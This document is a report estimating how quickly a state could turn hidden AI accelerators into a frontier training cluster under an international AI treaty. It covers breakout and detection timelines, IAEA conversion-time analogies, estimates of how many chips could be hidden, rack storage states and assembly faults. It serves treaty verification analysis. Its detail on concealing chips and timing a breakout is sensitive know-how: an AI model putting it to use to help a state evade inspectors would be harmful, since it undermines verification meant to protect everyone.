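# How long it takes to assemble hidden AI chips into a frontier training cluster

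## The parts of a training cluster and the idea of breakout time

Developers train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, on thousands of specialized processors, called accelerators or AI chips, that work together on a single calculation for weeks or months. The chips are expensive and only a few companies can make them, so many proposals for an international limit on AI development rely on controlling the hardware. States would cap the size of training runs or the number of chips each state may hold, declare what they own, and let inspectors check.

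A state that signs such an agreement could still hold back some chips, switched off in a warehouse or scattered across small sites, and bring them together later. Before the chips could train a model, the state would have to install and connect them, supply power and cooling, and get the whole cluster to run without constant faults. How long this takes matters to the other parties because they might notice the project and stop it before the cluster is ready.

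### From a boxed chip to a working cluster

The accelerator is the chip that does the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, which reached customers in 2022, can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory beside the processor. Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, and a newer Nvidia chip such as the B300 counts as more than two. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. No run reaches the chips' peak speed. Utilization, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, is often 30 to 50 percent, mostly because chips sit idle while waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

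An accelerator needs a server to run. The server has a general-purpose processor that starts the accelerator and feeds it data, along with ordinary memory, storage and a power supply. The usual H100 server holds eight accelerators with very fast direct links between them, because a large model does not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which is the memory of 25 H100s. Training needs several times as much again for working data. Each accelerator therefore holds a piece of the model and continually exchanges results with the others.

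Servers go into racks, which are cabinets about two meters tall that distribute power and carry cabling. In a rack-scale system such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, however, the whole cabinet of 72 accelerators works as one machine. A back-end network of switches, cables and optical links connects the racks. In each training step, every group of accelerators processes its own batch of data and calculates a correction to the model's parameters. The groups then combine their corrections over the network and update the model. A long run repeats this many thousands of times. Because no group can continue until the slowest has finished, one bad cable can delay thousands of chips.

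Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs far less traffic between chips than training does, since a small group of chips can handle each request alone. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limiting the bandwidth between accelerators hindered training more than inference. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that argues for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Developers can train over slower links with some loss of efficiency, but a state with plenty of chips and no fast network would still be better equipped for inference than for training.

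The building supplies electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat that air or liquid must carry away. An H100 needs well over a kilowatt, including its share of the server, network and cooling equipment, so 10,000 of them need more than 10 megawatts. After the power comes on, engineers have to test the machines, replace faulty parts and configure the software until a training run is stable, a stage the industry calls bring-up.

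### What breakout means

Hidden chips would threaten a treaty like the one that researchers at MIRI drafted in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require every set of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared and monitored facility. States would have 120 days to bring their chips in. The paper defines breakout as an attempt to create artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone else can stop it. On that definition, whether a six-month breakout is fast or slow depends on what the other side can do in six months.

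The limit of 16 chips works by making a forbidden training run very slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in about 28 hours, so a state with that many hidden chips would spend almost all of its breakout time assembling the cluster for a run of that size. Frontier runs are much larger, so training them would add a noticeable delay.

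Scher and colleagues concede that if existing chips survive, as they would under their plan, a state that decides to break the agreement might move quickly and leave others little time to stop it. If states instead dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter breakout time in order to keep today's AI services running, and they rely on verification and enforcement to compensate. Their draft treaty also lets its governing council limit annual chip production, so that no party can stockpile chips that would shorten its breakout time after withdrawal. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working chips until inspectors have certified their destruction.

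Storing chips also makes them harder to detect. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want verification to give warning before a violator gains any meaningful advantage, and several of the methods they list depend on a cluster's electricity use or heat. Those methods can't detect chips until somebody plugs them in, though customs records, financial data and informants can still expose chips in storage.

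### Five times on one line

Suppose a state decides on day 0 to use its hidden chips and starts work the same day. This timeline uses made-up figures to show the arithmetic.

| Day | Event | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The state decides to violate the limit and starts assembly | Start of assembly, breakout and detection time |
| 90 | Another party has evidence good enough to act on | Detection time: 90 days |
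| 120 | The cluster can train steadily | Assembly time: 120 days |
| 150 | Other states actually stop the project | Response time: 60 days, counted from detection |
| 210 | The forbidden model would have been ready | Breakout time: 210 days |

The warning margin is breakout time minus detection time and response time. Here it is 210 − (90 + 60), or 60 days. If the evidence arrives on day 170 instead of day 90, the margin falls to minus 20 days, and the violator finishes training before the response is complete. Preparation can also make the margin negative. A state with an empty, powered building and a network already in place might cut assembly from 120 days to 30, which reduces breakout time to 120 days and the margin to minus 30, even if detection is just as fast. A state can also start training on the first part of the cluster while technicians install the rest, so breakout time is assembly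 time plus training time, minus any overlap.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar comparison in an economic model of two rivals who have agreed to pause. If the weaker rival secretly resumes, the leader must detect the violation (a delay D) and react (a further delay ℓ) before the violator catches up at time T. This requires D + ℓ < T, as long as the agreed pause has more than T left to run. In the model, the leader reacts by restarting its own program, which a government can order at home. Stopping someone else's program is harder and would probably take longer.

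Detection is also a matter of chance, which a single figure on a timeline doesn't show. In Gan's model, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, so the probability of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With the model's illustrative payoffs and a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance of detection is just enough to remove the incentive to cheat. A state that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time, so monitoring that deters a government that weighs the payoffs may do little to stop one that is determined to cheat.

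### The nuclear model

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar measure for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "conversion time" for the time a state would need to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. The 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary lists an estimate for each form. The 2001 edition gives the timeliness goals, which are target detection times that inspectors use to decide how often to visit.

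| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated (spent) fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These goals apply to states where the agency has not been able to conclude that all nuclear material and activities are declared. It may allow more time in other states. In the agency's 2001 wording, detection time is the maximum time allowed between a diversion and its discovery, and it should roughly match conversion time. Detection time is therefore a target, while the 90 days in the timeline above are the delay that actually occurs.

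The conversion estimates are deliberately unfavorable to the inspectors. They assume that the violator already has every necessary facility, has rehearsed the process with dummy components, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb, and they exclude transport and final assembly. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, checked the shortest estimate, 7 to 10 days, against the Hiroshima bomb. Cochran found it reasonable because shipping dates implied that Los Alamos must have made the last uranium components in nine days or less. The one-month goal is harder to defend because it is longer than the conversion time it should match. Cochran also argues that both are far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for the agency's staff to write a report and its board to send one to the UN Security Council. If a system detects a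 diversion just as conversion ends, the warning margin is only the days needed for transport and assembly.

Much of this also applies to chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that weapon-usable material is the hardest part of a bomb to get, while design and assembly are relatively simple, so the agency tracks the material. Accelerators are similarly hard to get for a training cluster, because far fewer firms can make advanced chips than can supply power equipment and cooling. The form of a state's stock also matters in both cases. A complete rack is closer to use in a cluster than a loose board, much as metal is closer to use in a bomb than spent fuel.

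In both cases, the time needed also depends heavily on preparation. An Oak Ridge study cited by Cochran estimated that it would take four to six months to build a small, crude plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and then about a week to produce the first 10 kilograms. Having hidden chips but no building is like still having to build that plant, while having a finished, powered hall as well is roughly like having the plant ready. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) already applies the construction part of this reasoning to AI. Citing data from the research group Epoch AI, it puts the fastest build of a frontier data center so far at around 4 months and the fastest planned for a gigawatt site at 12, and recommends 4 months' notice for withdrawal from a treaty. It considers a state outside the treaty that has just acquired chips and is starting to build.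 An inspectorate for hidden chips that followed the IAEA's rule and assumed that the facilities already exist would have to plan for a shorter breakout time.

The comparison with nuclear material is weakest on quantity. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity," the approximate amount of material from which it cannot exclude a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Experts dispute these figures, and Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council wanted them cut by a factor of about eight, but the amount a bomb needs is at least constrained by physics. Nobody has a comparable number for chips. Scher and colleagues say that no one knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they chose 16 H100-equivalents largely for practical reasons, including that few individuals own that many. Chips also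 lack the sharp threshold that a chain reaction has, below which no bomb is possible. Half the chips can often train the same model in about twice the time.

A stockpile of chips also becomes more useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10,000 stored accelerators could, after two years, train a model that would have required 90,000 when they were first stored. A single invention can have a larger effect. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. The draft treaty restricts research partly to slow this progress.

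Growing computing power has a similar effect in Gan's model. A follower that needs 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start of an agreement needs 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 if it starts two years later. A requirement to detect violations within a year is therefore adequate only at the start of the pause. If a violation begins a year in and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the requirement, but the follower would already have caught up.

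Timeliness goals apply to material that a state has declared and inspectors have measured, so each visit can reveal a shortfall. If a state never declared some of its chips, inspectors have no record of them and can't notice that they are missing, however often they visit declared sites. Even with uranium and plutonium, which emit radiation that inspectors can detect, Baker recounts that safeguards focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq nearly built a weapon this way in the early 1990s. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gave the agency more power to look for undeclared facilities.

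## How large the cluster must be and how many chips could be hidden

The size a hidden cluster needs depends on the violator's goal. A violator might want to train a model that a treaty forbids as dangerous, which takes a certain amount of computation regardless of how much everyone else has, or to keep pace with the leading laboratories, whose clusters keep growing. "Frontier cluster" can mean a cluster large enough for either goal, but the sizes required differ greatly. In late 2026, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could be far larger than needed to train a forbidden model and still have less than a tenth of the capacity of the biggest single site.

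Which test matters more depends on the treaty. Under a general halt like the one in the MIRI draft, legal laboratories stop advancing, so a hidden project gains on them by making any progress. If members may keep training under supervision, a hidden project has to keep up with much larger legal ones.

### The largest sites and training runs

The AI data center with the most electrical capacity in November 2026 was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), it had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the supply for the computing equipment alone. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

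Sites rank differently by computing capacity than by power, because some chips do more arithmetic per watt. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) treats Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity. It estimates from satellite images that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has roughly 7 percent as much. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which would give Colossus 2 about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had earlier projected 1.4 million for 2026. All of these figures are uncertain. Even for Horinger, which analysts can watch from above, the estimate was 89,000 until a revision in early November.

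Epoch AI finds that the largest single site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and that this record has doubled every seven months since. If legal builders keep up that pace, a hidden stock that doesn't grow will halve relative to the largest site every seven months.

Even so, most of the world's chips are outside the largest data centers. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 very large sites, built or under construction, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27 percent of capacity deployed worldwide. That implies a world total of about 44 million.

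Outsiders know less about training runs than about data centers. The largest run listed in *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch's data, is Grok 4 from xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is second, at 4 × 10²⁶. The biggest runs of late 2026 are probably larger. Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's run in about five days at the 8-bit rate per chip that Scher and colleagues assume. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4.5 but, according to the same list, used only about a sixth as much computation, so a violator might not have to match the largest run to get an equally capable model.

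### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty sets its limits far below frontier scale. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4, and requires supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100-equivalents and to 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount that 16 H100s carry. The memory limit covers chips that are slow at arithmetic but can still hold a large model.

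Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the training limits. The owner of an undeclared cluster just under the limit could do small training runs, but a forbidden run would take two years or more. They think the small runs are probably acceptable as long as the treaty also restricts research. Sixteen H100s sold for around $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would come near the limit.

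A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites of 100,000 chips easily and sites of 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and they think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They are therefore not confident that anyone can enforce even a limit of 16 chips, although they would let the treaty's inspectorate cut it to 8 if necessary. They also considered a staged start, in which states would declare sites above 100,000 chips in the first 10 days and sites above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build up their search, but also give a cheating state more time to empty its smaller sites.

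A hidden cluster would most likely be larger than the legal limit but smaller than what inspectors can reliably find. A cluster of a thousand H100-equivalents is more than 60 times the limit and could perform more than 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

### How much a state could keep back

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, includes an attempt to estimate the size of a hidden chip stock in its accompanying material. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its "Plan A," the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), Brendan Halstead led the modeling of covert projects.

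In a supplement on such projects, the team considers a Chinese diversion that begins a year before the deal. The team estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, though the United States might find evidence that raises suspicion. The team assumes that both countries are competent, China at diverting chips and the United States at carrying out the plan's policies. The hidden share could be larger if China started three years ahead or if the United States traced chips carelessly.

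Because there are so few chip factories to check, investigators can trace chips by starting from total production and subtracting every chip they can locate. In the scenario Hamamoto describes, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their holdings first. Within a year, investigators have accounted for every company with more than 0.001 percent of world capacity, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1 percent of sales still can't be traced, mostly because smugglers didn't record their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal half of these chips in data centers, and the two governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

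That leaves 0.5 percent of the world's chips unaccounted for, a figure that includes lost chips of every kind in every country. The team's median estimate for a competent Chinese diversion is also roughly 0.5 percent, but it includes only the chips that one government could gather for a single project.

Another version of the median, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is roughly consistent with 0.5 percent of the scenario's world total. If 2,800 is 0.001 percent, that total is about 280 million, and 0.5 percent of it is 1.4 million. The 1.5 million figure does not account for the chance that the United States detects the project. In the branch of the scenario where China does cheat, the assumed stock is smaller, at about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. That share is half the median but well within the range. The world total is presumably lower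 in this branch because it is for an earlier date, before another round of chips had shipped.

The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, gives a less favorable figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He writes that investigators could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and he treats the remaining 1.5 percent as the most China could hide. His figure therefore corresponds to the top of the supplement's range and doesn't contradict the median.

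The number of chips these percentages represent depends heavily on when a deal begins. The team modeled 2029, so applying its percentages to 2026 gives only a rough estimate.

| Estimate | Share of world capacity | With 44 million worldwide (July 2026) | With 280 million worldwide (scenario, 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 44,000 | 280,000 |
| Median | 0.5% | 220,000 | 1.4 million |
| High | 1.4% | 620,000 | 3.9 million |

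Estimates of chip smuggling provide a check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. The low end is close to the nearly 300,000 documented in indictments and press investigations, and the rest of the range allows for undetected smuggling. The median equals 1.5 percent of the world total in July 2026, and a larger share of the smaller total at the end of 2025, so it is above the top of the supplement's range.

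The comparison is inexact because smugglers had several years and faced no treaty inspectors inside China, and some of their chips may be in data centers that satellites would reveal. But the figures suggest that more than 1.4 percent could be hidden if tracing goes badly.

A state could also hold back chips that it bought legally or made itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Some of this is capacity that Chinese companies use remotely through cloud services, which the government couldn't hide because the chips are in someone else's data centers. Setting aside 500,000 H100-equivalents would take at least 18 percent of the central estimate away from current users, and China's AI companies would surely notice. Setting aside 1.5 million would take more than half.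 The scenario's larger stocks are plausible for 2029, when China would presumably have many more chips, but much less so for a deal signed now.

### The same stock against both tests

The 500,000 H100-equivalents in the scenario's cheating branch could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about half an hour and repeat Grok 4's run in 12 days. This would be an enormous violation of any fixed threshold proposed for a treaty so far, but a small project by 2029 standards. In the scenario, about 100 million H100-equivalents, half the world's total, are used for AI research and development. That is 200 times the hidden stock, though it is divided among many competing companies. The team expects a covert project to have about one-thirtieth of the computing capacity that the leading laboratories had before the deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, argued in the interview behind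 *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the legal ones.

Keeping pace with the leading laboratories takes more computing than one large training run. Hamamoto reports estimates, which Kokotajlo cited to a US Senate subcommittee, that these laboratories use around half their computing capacity for AI research and development. A violator that only wants to repeat a known training method can skip many of the experiments behind it, but has to run its own if it wants to overtake the leaders.

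Plan A is designed to widen the gap between legal and hidden computing capacity. Legal capacity grows to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, when a hidden stock of 1.5 million would be 0.0025 percent of the total. A hidden project could still copy many new methods, because almost all research becomes public. But Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that even with 1.5 percent of the capacity that existed at the start, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The growth in legal capacity also makes inspection harder, because inspectors have to account for an ever larger percentage of the world's chips to rule out a hidden stock of a given size.

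All of this depends on the legal projects continuing to advance. A member of the team has acknowledged that 100,000 hidden chips, which would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, might bring a real one if the world shut down AI development and dismantled chip production. Over a decade of stalled negotiations, the hidden project might make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while no one else made progress. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research might not prevent this, because a government hiding chips could hide a research team too. Inspectors therefore need to worry about smaller hidden clusters under a treaty that stops more of the legal development.

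### Four cluster sizes

The rest of this report uses four cluster sizes as reference points, from one that barely matters to one that would rank among the world's largest. The last column gives the computation each could do in 90 days at the rate Scher and colleagues assume.

| H100-equivalents | Point of comparison | Share of Colossus 2 | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 60 times the MIRI limit, but below the size at which Plan A traces every company's chips | 0.08% | 8 × 10²⁴ |
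| 10,000 | The size at which Plan A's first declarations begin | 0.8% | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | The largest site in the world in September 2024 | 8% | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 500,000 | The hidden stock in the scenario's cheating branch | About 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |

That rate is somewhat optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization, the totals would be 60 percent lower. The smallest cluster would still pass 10²⁴ FLOP within the 90 days, but the 100,000-chip cluster would fall short of Grok 4's total, which it exceeds at the faster rate. Each cluster size counts only the chips working together on one run, and a state with a larger stock might divide it among several clusters.

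An H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic, so two clusters with the same H100-equivalent total can contain very different numbers of chips. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents come from about 112,000 Huawei Ascend processors. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need nearly 140,000 of these Ascend processors, or fewer than 50,000 Nvidia B300s. With the Huawei chips, a violator would have to install, test and connect almost three times as many processors.

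## The condition in which chips are stored, from loose boards to liquid-cooled racks

The work of assembling a cluster depends on the form in which the chips were stored as well as their number. A chip can come out of storage on a bare circuit board or as one of 72 in a finished rack, and the difference can amount to weeks of labor. The form of storage also affects how well the hardware keeps and how easily inspectors would recognize a violation.

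### Four states of readiness

Server makers grade how complete equipment is on a scale from L1 to L12. Gonzalez, Wächter and colleagues explain the scale in *Liquid Cooling Integration and Logistics White Paper*, written for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. An L6 product is a case with a motherboard in it, and an L10 product is a complete server that can run an operating system. At L11 the servers sit in a rack with their network equipment, and at L12 the rack also has its software. But Gigabyte's *Server manufacturing levels* uses L12 for several racks that work together as a cluster. On this scale, stored chips fall into four states.

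| State in storage | Approximate level | Work left before training |
|---|---|---|
| Loose accelerator boards | Below L10 | Find compatible servers, fit boards and cooling parts, wire and test each server, then do all the work in the next row |
| Complete air-cooled servers | L10 | Mount servers in racks, connect power and networks, match software versions, test |
| Complete liquid-cooled racks | L11 | Move racks in, connect coolant, power and the back-end network, check for leaks, test |
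| Installed cluster, switched off | L12 | Restore power and cooling, replace whatever fails to start, test again |

Loose boards need the most work, though parts that fit older chips should be easier to find. Nvidia (2024) gave the Open Compute Project the design of its eight-chip H100 baseboard, which became the de facto standard for AI servers. A GB200 board carries two accelerators and a general-purpose processor, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, but Nvidia designed it for the liquid-cooled trays of one kind of rack.

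A complete eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy. The usual version uses fans for cooling, so it has no coolant to leak or spoil.

A switched-off cluster needs the least work, but it already occupies a building with a large power supply. It may also not restart cleanly. Gonzalez and colleagues tell operators to save their data before a shutdown because nobody can guarantee that an old device will restart as expected, though they give no failure rate. They also recommend collecting passwords and notes on each machine's peculiarities, which a secret project could easily lose if its staff changed during years of storage.

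### Inside an NVL72 rack

The GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the GB300 NVL72, have the same layout. The cabinet is 2.24 meters high, 60 centimeters wide and 1.2 meters deep, according to *Case Study*, a presentation by an Nvidia engineer (Norton, 2025). Its 18 compute trays look like thin drawers. According to Nvidia's *Hardware*, each tray holds four accelerators and two general-purpose processors, for a total of 72 accelerators. Nine switch trays in the middle of the cabinet route data between the accelerators.

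At the back of the rack, four upright cartridges hold more than 5,000 copper cables, which let each accelerator exchange data with any other at 1.8 terabytes a second. A copper bar distributes electricity, and upright pipes called manifolds carry coolant in and out. When a technician slides a tray in, its connectors align automatically with the cartridges, the bar and the manifolds. Together the connectors and frame have to withstand 6,000 pounds of force, so Nvidia added more than 100 pounds of steel to the design.

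A full GB200 rack weighs 1.36 metric tons, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* (2024). Nvidia puts the rack's power consumption at about 120 kilowatts, and SemiAnalysis arrives at 123.6 kilowatts by including losses in power conversion. Lenovo's version of the GB300 rack releases 118 kilowatts of heat into liquid and 18 into air, so even a liquid-cooled rack needs strong air cooling.

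A GB300 rack performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ 8-bit operations a second, according to *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* (Tom's Hardware). An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵, twice its 16-bit rate, so one rack equals roughly 180 H100s. That is 11 times the MIRI draft's limit for an undeclared cluster. The smallest of the four reference clusters would need six racks, the cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents about 560, and the largest about 2,800.

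### What a violator loses by taking a rack apart

Factories test liquid-cooled equipment in several steps, and a violator who took a rack apart would have to repeat some of them. In the sequence Gonzalez and colleagues describe, the manufacturer fills the cooling loop with gas to check for leaks, replaces the gas with coolant, and then runs the processors under a realistic load. The rack leaves the factory either full of coolant or drained. A drained rack needs another leak check, a refill and a trial run at its destination, preferably in a separate room where a leak can't damage other machines.

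ASUS tests racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, both tray by tray and as complete units, because only the whole-rack test checks the links between trays and the rack's power delivery. ServeTheHome, a hardware news site, describes a cooling system at ASUS sized for several megawatts and climate chambers that can hold entire racks. A hidden project would probably have no such laboratory, so it would have to test its racks in the hall where it installs them.

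If a violator pulls out the trays to make a rack easier to carry, it has to redo the coolant connections and the whole-rack tests, but not the wiring, because the cables inside each tray stay in place and the cartridges can stay in the frame. In Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack*, a trained technician fills a dry tray with coolant, drives out the air and slides the tray in. If any connector is damaged or dirty, the technician must replace the whole tray. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents has about 15,000 compute and switch trays, so if just 1 percent had damaged or dirty connectors, the violator would need 150 replacements. Nvidia's service manual refers owners to Nvidia's support staff for help with moving a GB200 system and recommends a stress test before use.

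Taking the trays apart would add far more assembly time. Andrew Bell, who heads hardware engineering at Nvidia, says in Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn’t need cables* that a GB200 or GB300 compute tray has 50 or 60 cables and takes two to three hours to assemble. When production began, he says, workers had about a 20 percent chance of getting a tray right the first time. The rate rose with practice, but each new factory team had to learn the job again, and a secret project's technicians would have to learn it too.

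The 560 racks in the 100,000 cluster contain about 10,000 compute trays. Suppose a violator had stored them as parts and set up 100 workbenches that ran 20 hours a day. At two to three hours a tray, assembly would take 10 to 15 days if every tray worked on the first attempt. If only one attempt in five succeeded and each failure meant starting over, it would take 50 to 75 days. The actual time would probably be between these estimates, since workers can often repair a bad connection without rebuilding the tray. These estimates assume that no cables or cooling parts are missing.

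### Overheating, leaks and cable faults in the first racks

Even experienced manufacturers had trouble with the GB200 rack. In 2024, Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia redesigns 72-GPU AI server racks after Blackwell GPUs overheat* relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that the chips overheated when 72 of them ran together. Nvidia reportedly asked its suppliers for several changes to the rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* (2025), based on reporting by the Financial Times, also lists coolant leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. Shipments began only at the end of the first quarter of 2025, a year after Nvidia announced the product.

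Later in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Large-scale shipments of Nvidia GB300 servers tipped to start in September* (2025) noted that leaks were still widely reported even as GB200 racks shipped in large numbers. The same article describes a smoother changeover to the GB300, for which manufacturers could apply what they had learned.

Some of this evidence is weak. The Information relied on unnamed Nvidia employees and customers. Wccftech's *Taiwanese Server Manufacturers Deny Overheating Issues with NVIDIA’s GB200 AI Servers* reports that manufacturers dismissed later accounts of flaws as speculation and said production was on schedule, but those companies had racks to sell. Bell was also promoting a product, the GB200's replacement. Still, the 20 percent figure comes from a named executive of the company that designed the tray, and it is the strongest public evidence that these machines were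 hard to build.

The date of manufacture therefore matters for a hidden stock. Stored GB300 racks would have a design that corrects most of these faults, while a state with early GB200 racks might have to find and fix them itself. Either kind of rack could leak, because a coolant fitting can fail whenever a technician disconnects and reconnects it.

### What Vera Rubin changed

The Vera Rubin design removes most of the assembly work. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, describe it as the second generation of the same rack architecture. Its trays have no fans, and Nvidia used the space to replace the internal cables with a fixed connector board. Bell told Fast Company that a tray now takes five minutes to build and has a 95 percent chance of being assembled correctly the first time, even in a new factory. At that speed, the same 100 workbenches could finish 10,000 trays in just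 over eight hours.

Other published figures differ slightly. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) gives an assembly time of 100 minutes for a GB300 tray and an 18-fold reduction for Vera Rubin, which also comes to between five and six minutes. By July 2026 Nvidia was advertising one minute. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reports that installation in a data center takes two hours instead of two days. These are Nvidia's claims about its own product, but even if assembly took five times as long as Bell says, it would no longer cause much delay.

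A violator with an intact rack can skip tray assembly. On June 1, 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave (2026) announced that it was the first cloud provider to operate a fully validated Vera Rubin rack. Three or four people moved the rack from the truck into the building, according to Mujtaba's *The World’s Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin NVL72*. CoreWeave's announcement gives no duration, but Mentat's *Six hours off the truck* (2026), a brief secondary summary, reports that the rack passed diagnostics about six and a half hours after delivery.

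Six and a half hours is too optimistic for planning. Mentat also mentions a mandatory 147-hour stress test, which can't have finished between the delivery on May 31 and the announcement the next day. With the test, one rack takes about a week, although many racks can run it at the same time. CoreWeave also had a suitable building and help from Dell and Nvidia, and Nvidia writes that months of joint engineering came first.

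Few Vera Rubin racks existed before mid-2026, so a stock hidden by now would be mostly older hardware. A state that starts hiding chips in 2028 or 2029 could store machines that are much quicker to put into service.

### What years in storage do to the hardware

Most of the evidence on storage comes from manufacturers' instructions, which list what can go wrong but rarely how often it does. The problem they cover most is leftover water. IBM's *Water cooling system specification and requirements* tells owners to ship and store cooling loops dry, because moisture allows corrosion and the growth of bacteria and fungi, which can block the narrow channels that cool the processors. One form of corrosion makes small pits in copper tubes, and IBM says these typically cause leaks after about two years. This is one of the few published figures, and it applies to tubes in contact with water, so a dry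 loop should last longer.

Manufacturers fill dry cooling loops with nitrogen to keep out air and moisture. Lenovo notes that the gas slowly escapes, so a low pressure reading doesn't prove that a tray has a leak. Gonzalez and colleagues call for regular pressure checks and refills during long storage, and they warn that coolant left in a machine can deteriorate over years. An idle cluster with full cooling loops needs even more attention. IBM prescribes a bacteria test every three months and a yearly check of the chemical that protects the metal. Keeping a hidden stock in good condition would therefore require regular visits, each with a small risk of exposure.

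In *The Complexities of Shipping Liquid Cooling AI Systems*, Chen reports long-term tests of running racks at Meta that tracked coolant flow, pressure and cooling capacity. The metal plates that cool the accelerators had faster corrosion around them when the coolant was hotter. This shows which parts are vulnerable, but not how fast they deteriorate in storage, because a cold rack without coolant doesn't face the same conditions. Chen also warns that coolant expands when it freezes, which is a risk for a rack stored with coolant in an unheated building.

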